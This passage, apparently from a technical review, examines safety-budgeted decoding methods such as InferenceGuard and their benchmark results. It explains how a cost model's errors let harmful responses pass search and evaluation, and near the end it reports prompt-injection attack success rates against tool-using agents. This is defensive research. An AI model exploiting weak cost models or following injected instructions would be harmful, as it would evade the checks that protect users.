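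InferenceGuard chooses from a finite number of samples rather than computing this optimal policy, and none of those samples may be safe. If each continuation has a 1% chance of being safe, a set of 128 contains no safe one 28% of the time. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that a good selection rule doesn't settle how many samples the search needs, so their algorithm forbids failed tokens and tries again, but it makes only two attempts per block. If both fail, it continues with unsafe text and may return a response that is over budget. Returning a refusal that the cost model has already approved would prevent this, but the published algorithm doesn't do so.

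The theory also assumes that costs are never negative. In one set of tests, the average costs were between −1.05 and −0.5, so the cost model must give some text a negative score. Harmless sentences could then restore budget that a harmful passage has used.

### Safety, reward and computing time

In the June 2025 version of the paper, Ji and colleagues tested four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Alpaca had no safety training, while Beaver already had a good deal. The other two were Vicuna and Llama 3.1. The budget was 10 throughout. These are the results for Alpaca and Beaver on PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of safety-critical prompts:

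| Method | Alpaca: reward | Alpaca: within budget | Alpaca: seconds | Beaver: reward | Beaver: within budget | Beaver: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 6.15 | 29.5% | 0.7 | 5.83 | 75.9% | 0.8 |
| Best-of-N, Lagrangian | 5.31 | 49.4% | 8.0 | 6.58 | 85.7% | 14.5 |
| Best-of-N, safety state | 7.22 | 58.6% | 9.8 | 9.05 | 97.2% | 9.6 |
| Beam search, Lagrangian | 6.58 | 50.2% | 14.5 | 8.63 | 87.4% | 16.0 |
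| Beam search, safety state | 8.29 | 58.9% | 14.6 | 10.31 | 97.4% | 9.8 |
| ARGS with cost model | 0.19 | 81.6% | 55.7 | 0.01 | 98.4% | 64.3 |
| InferenceGuard | 7.08 | 88.1% | 16.3 | 10.26 | 99.7% | 10.0 |
| InferenceGuard with critic | 6.50 | 94.5% | 15.1 | 10.27 | 100% | 9.8 |

Best-of-N generates 128 complete responses and picks the best one, while beam search selects block by block. The Lagrangian versions used a multiplier of 5.

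The safety state raised both reward and safety compared with the Lagrangian versions. For Alpaca, though, most of the improvement in safety came from the rest of the method. Replacing the Lagrangian penalty with the safety state in beam search added 9 percentage points, InferenceGuard's search added another 29, and the critic added 6.

Best-of-N with the safety state should pick a safe response whenever its samples include one, so Alpaca seems to have produced none in 128 attempts for about 41% of the prompts. That would almost never happen if every response had the same 29.5% chance of being safe. Some prompts must therefore lead Alpaca to unsafe answers almost every time, and sampling more in the same way would help little. Forbidding the failed tokens forces the model to write something different.

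A higher Lagrange multiplier didn't help Alpaca much either. With a multiplier of 10 and 256 samples, best-of-N stayed within budget for only 55% of prompts. For Beaver, the paper's tables give different results for Lagrangian beam search with a multiplier of 5. One table lists the same reward and safety rate that the main table gives for the safety-state version. Multipliers of 2.5 and 10 gave safety rates of 87% and 88%, so the main table is probably right.

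On HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful instructions, InferenceGuard raised the share of Vicuna's responses that stayed within budget from 48% to 96.7%. For Llama on PKU-SafeRLHF, it raised the share from 53.2% to 90.9%. ARGS with the cost model reached 94.0% in the Llama test, although Ji and colleagues write that InferenceGuard had the highest safety rate with all models. The reward for ARGS was only 0.05, against 0.44 for InferenceGuard, and they note that most ARGS answers were very short.

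InferenceGuard's extra safety takes computing time, more than 20 times as long as Alpaca alone and about 12 times as long as Beaver alone. A smaller search, with 32 samples and blocks of 64 tokens, was much faster. With Beaver, it took 2 seconds per response and stayed within budget for 99.2% of prompts, compared with 1.4 seconds and 88.1% for best-of-N. Ji and colleagues consider the extra time manageable given the gain in safety.

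### When the cost model is wrong

All these safety rates come from the same cost model that guided the search, so a harmful response with a low cost score counts as safe in both the search and the evaluation. The rates can also depend heavily on which cost model is used. On the HH-RLHF prompts, Vicuna alone stayed within budget 95% of the time and Llama alone only 23.5%. Ji and colleagues used a different cost model for Llama, which probably explains more of the gap than any difference in how harmful the answers were.

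Searching through many candidates can also make the cost model's errors worse. Suppose all 128 candidates are harmful, and the cost model has an independent 2% chance of misclassifying each one as safe. There is then a 92% chance that it misclassifies at least one, and the search will select a misclassified candidate because the others receive the penalty.

Ji and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee depends on the cost model. As a check, they had another language model, a version of DeepSeek-R1, compare the responses with those of Alpaca alone. It rated the responses from InferenceGuard with the critic as less harmful in 76.8% of comparisons, which supports the claim that they are less harmful. But beam search with the safety state, using 256 samples, reached 75%, so InferenceGuard's large lead over beam search nearly disappeared with a different judge. Ji and colleagues leave jailbreaks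 (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) to future work.

### Other ways to limit harm in text

Other researchers have kept the constraint on average cost. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (2025) treats text generation as a constrained MDP with limits on expected cost. In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) use a small set of prompts to choose the Lagrange multiplier instead of setting it by hand. Raising the multiplier never raises the average cost of their ideal policy, so a binary search finds the lowest value that meets the limit. For a small Llama model, this was 0.6; lower values broke the limit, and higher ones reduced helpfulness unnecessarily. The method doesn't track a budget within each response, and harmless answers to some prompts can offset a harmful answer to another.

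The results of Chittepu and colleagues also depended on which model judged harm. Scores from a separate cost model differed greatly between a penalty weight of zero and the calibrated weight, while GPT-4o-mini's scores barely differed. They argue that GPT-4o-mini doesn't separate harmlessness from helpfulness well, since its ratings of the two had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the specialised models. This could explain why its scores didn't show an improvement, but the evidence for the improvement would again come from a learned cost model.

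A budget gives a firmer guarantee when the program can calculate exactly how much of it each step uses and always has an option that uses none. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) uses such a budget to reduce the risk of copyright infringement. Each token uses an amount equal to the distance between the program's probabilities and those of a safe reference model. The program saves any unused allowance for later tokens. With a budget of 100 for 200 tokens, the basic allowance is 0.5 per token. If the first 100 tokens use only 10 in total, the other 100 can use 0.9 each on average. The paper proves that the total distance stays within the budget. The program always has a permitted choice, because copying the reference model's probabilities uses none of the budget. The guarantee only limits the distance from the reference model, so it depends on that model being safe.

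Text generation can also be terminated early. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) checks a response for harm while the model is writing it and can stop it partway through. The check reuses the model's internal calculations and takes about 25 milliseconds regardless of the text's length, whereas a conventional external filter takes nearly 500 milliseconds for a 10,000-token response. Like early termination at the first cost, this method doesn't need to track a remaining budget.

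### Budgets for agents that use tools

An agent that can call tools may do harm through a series of steps that each look acceptable. Pan, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety*, therefore give all the steps of a task one shared budget. The state includes the accumulated cost, which comes from a set of rules and a language model's assessment of each step. Before a step, the system samples possible outputs and checks whether their risk fits the remaining budget $B_t$:

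$$\int_\alpha^1 \sigma(u)\,F^{-1}(u)\,du \le B_t.$$

$F^{-1}(u)$ is the cost at quantile $u$, so at $u = 0.95$ only 5% of outcomes have a higher cost. The weights $\sigma(u)$ add up to 1 and are largest for the highest-cost outcomes. If all the weights were equal, the left side would be the CVaR of the next step.

This check doesn't guarantee that the whole task stays within budget. With equal weights and $\alpha = 0.9$, a step can pass with almost a 10% chance of overspending. If ten steps each had that risk, the chance of overspending at least once would be about 65%.

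Pan and colleagues tested the method against prompt injection, in which an attacker gives the agent malicious instructions. Direct attacks put the instructions in the prompt, and indirect attacks put them in material the agent reads while working. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Model and attack | No defence | Best other defence | Shared budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, direct | 87.8% | 71.3% | 43.5% |
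| Llama 3 70B, indirect | 45.5% | 34.5% | 14.0% |
| Qwen2 72B, direct | 94.5% | 56.2% | 48.4% |
| Qwen2 72B, indirect | 23.8% | 17.5% | 17.1% |

With Llama, the agent's performance without attacks rose slightly, from 55.5% to 58.3%, so the method didn't improve safety by blocking ordinary work. Still, more than 40% of direct attacks succeeded against each model. Either the cost scores for these attacks were too low or the budget was too large.

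Some agents also track budgets for resources. In *Spend Less, Reason Better* (2026), the state includes how many tool calls and tokens the agent has left, and the agent cannot exceed either limit. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) covers costs more generally and includes the remaining budget in the text the agent reads. As with Sauté, the agent can overspend during training and learn from it, and a user can set a different budget after training.
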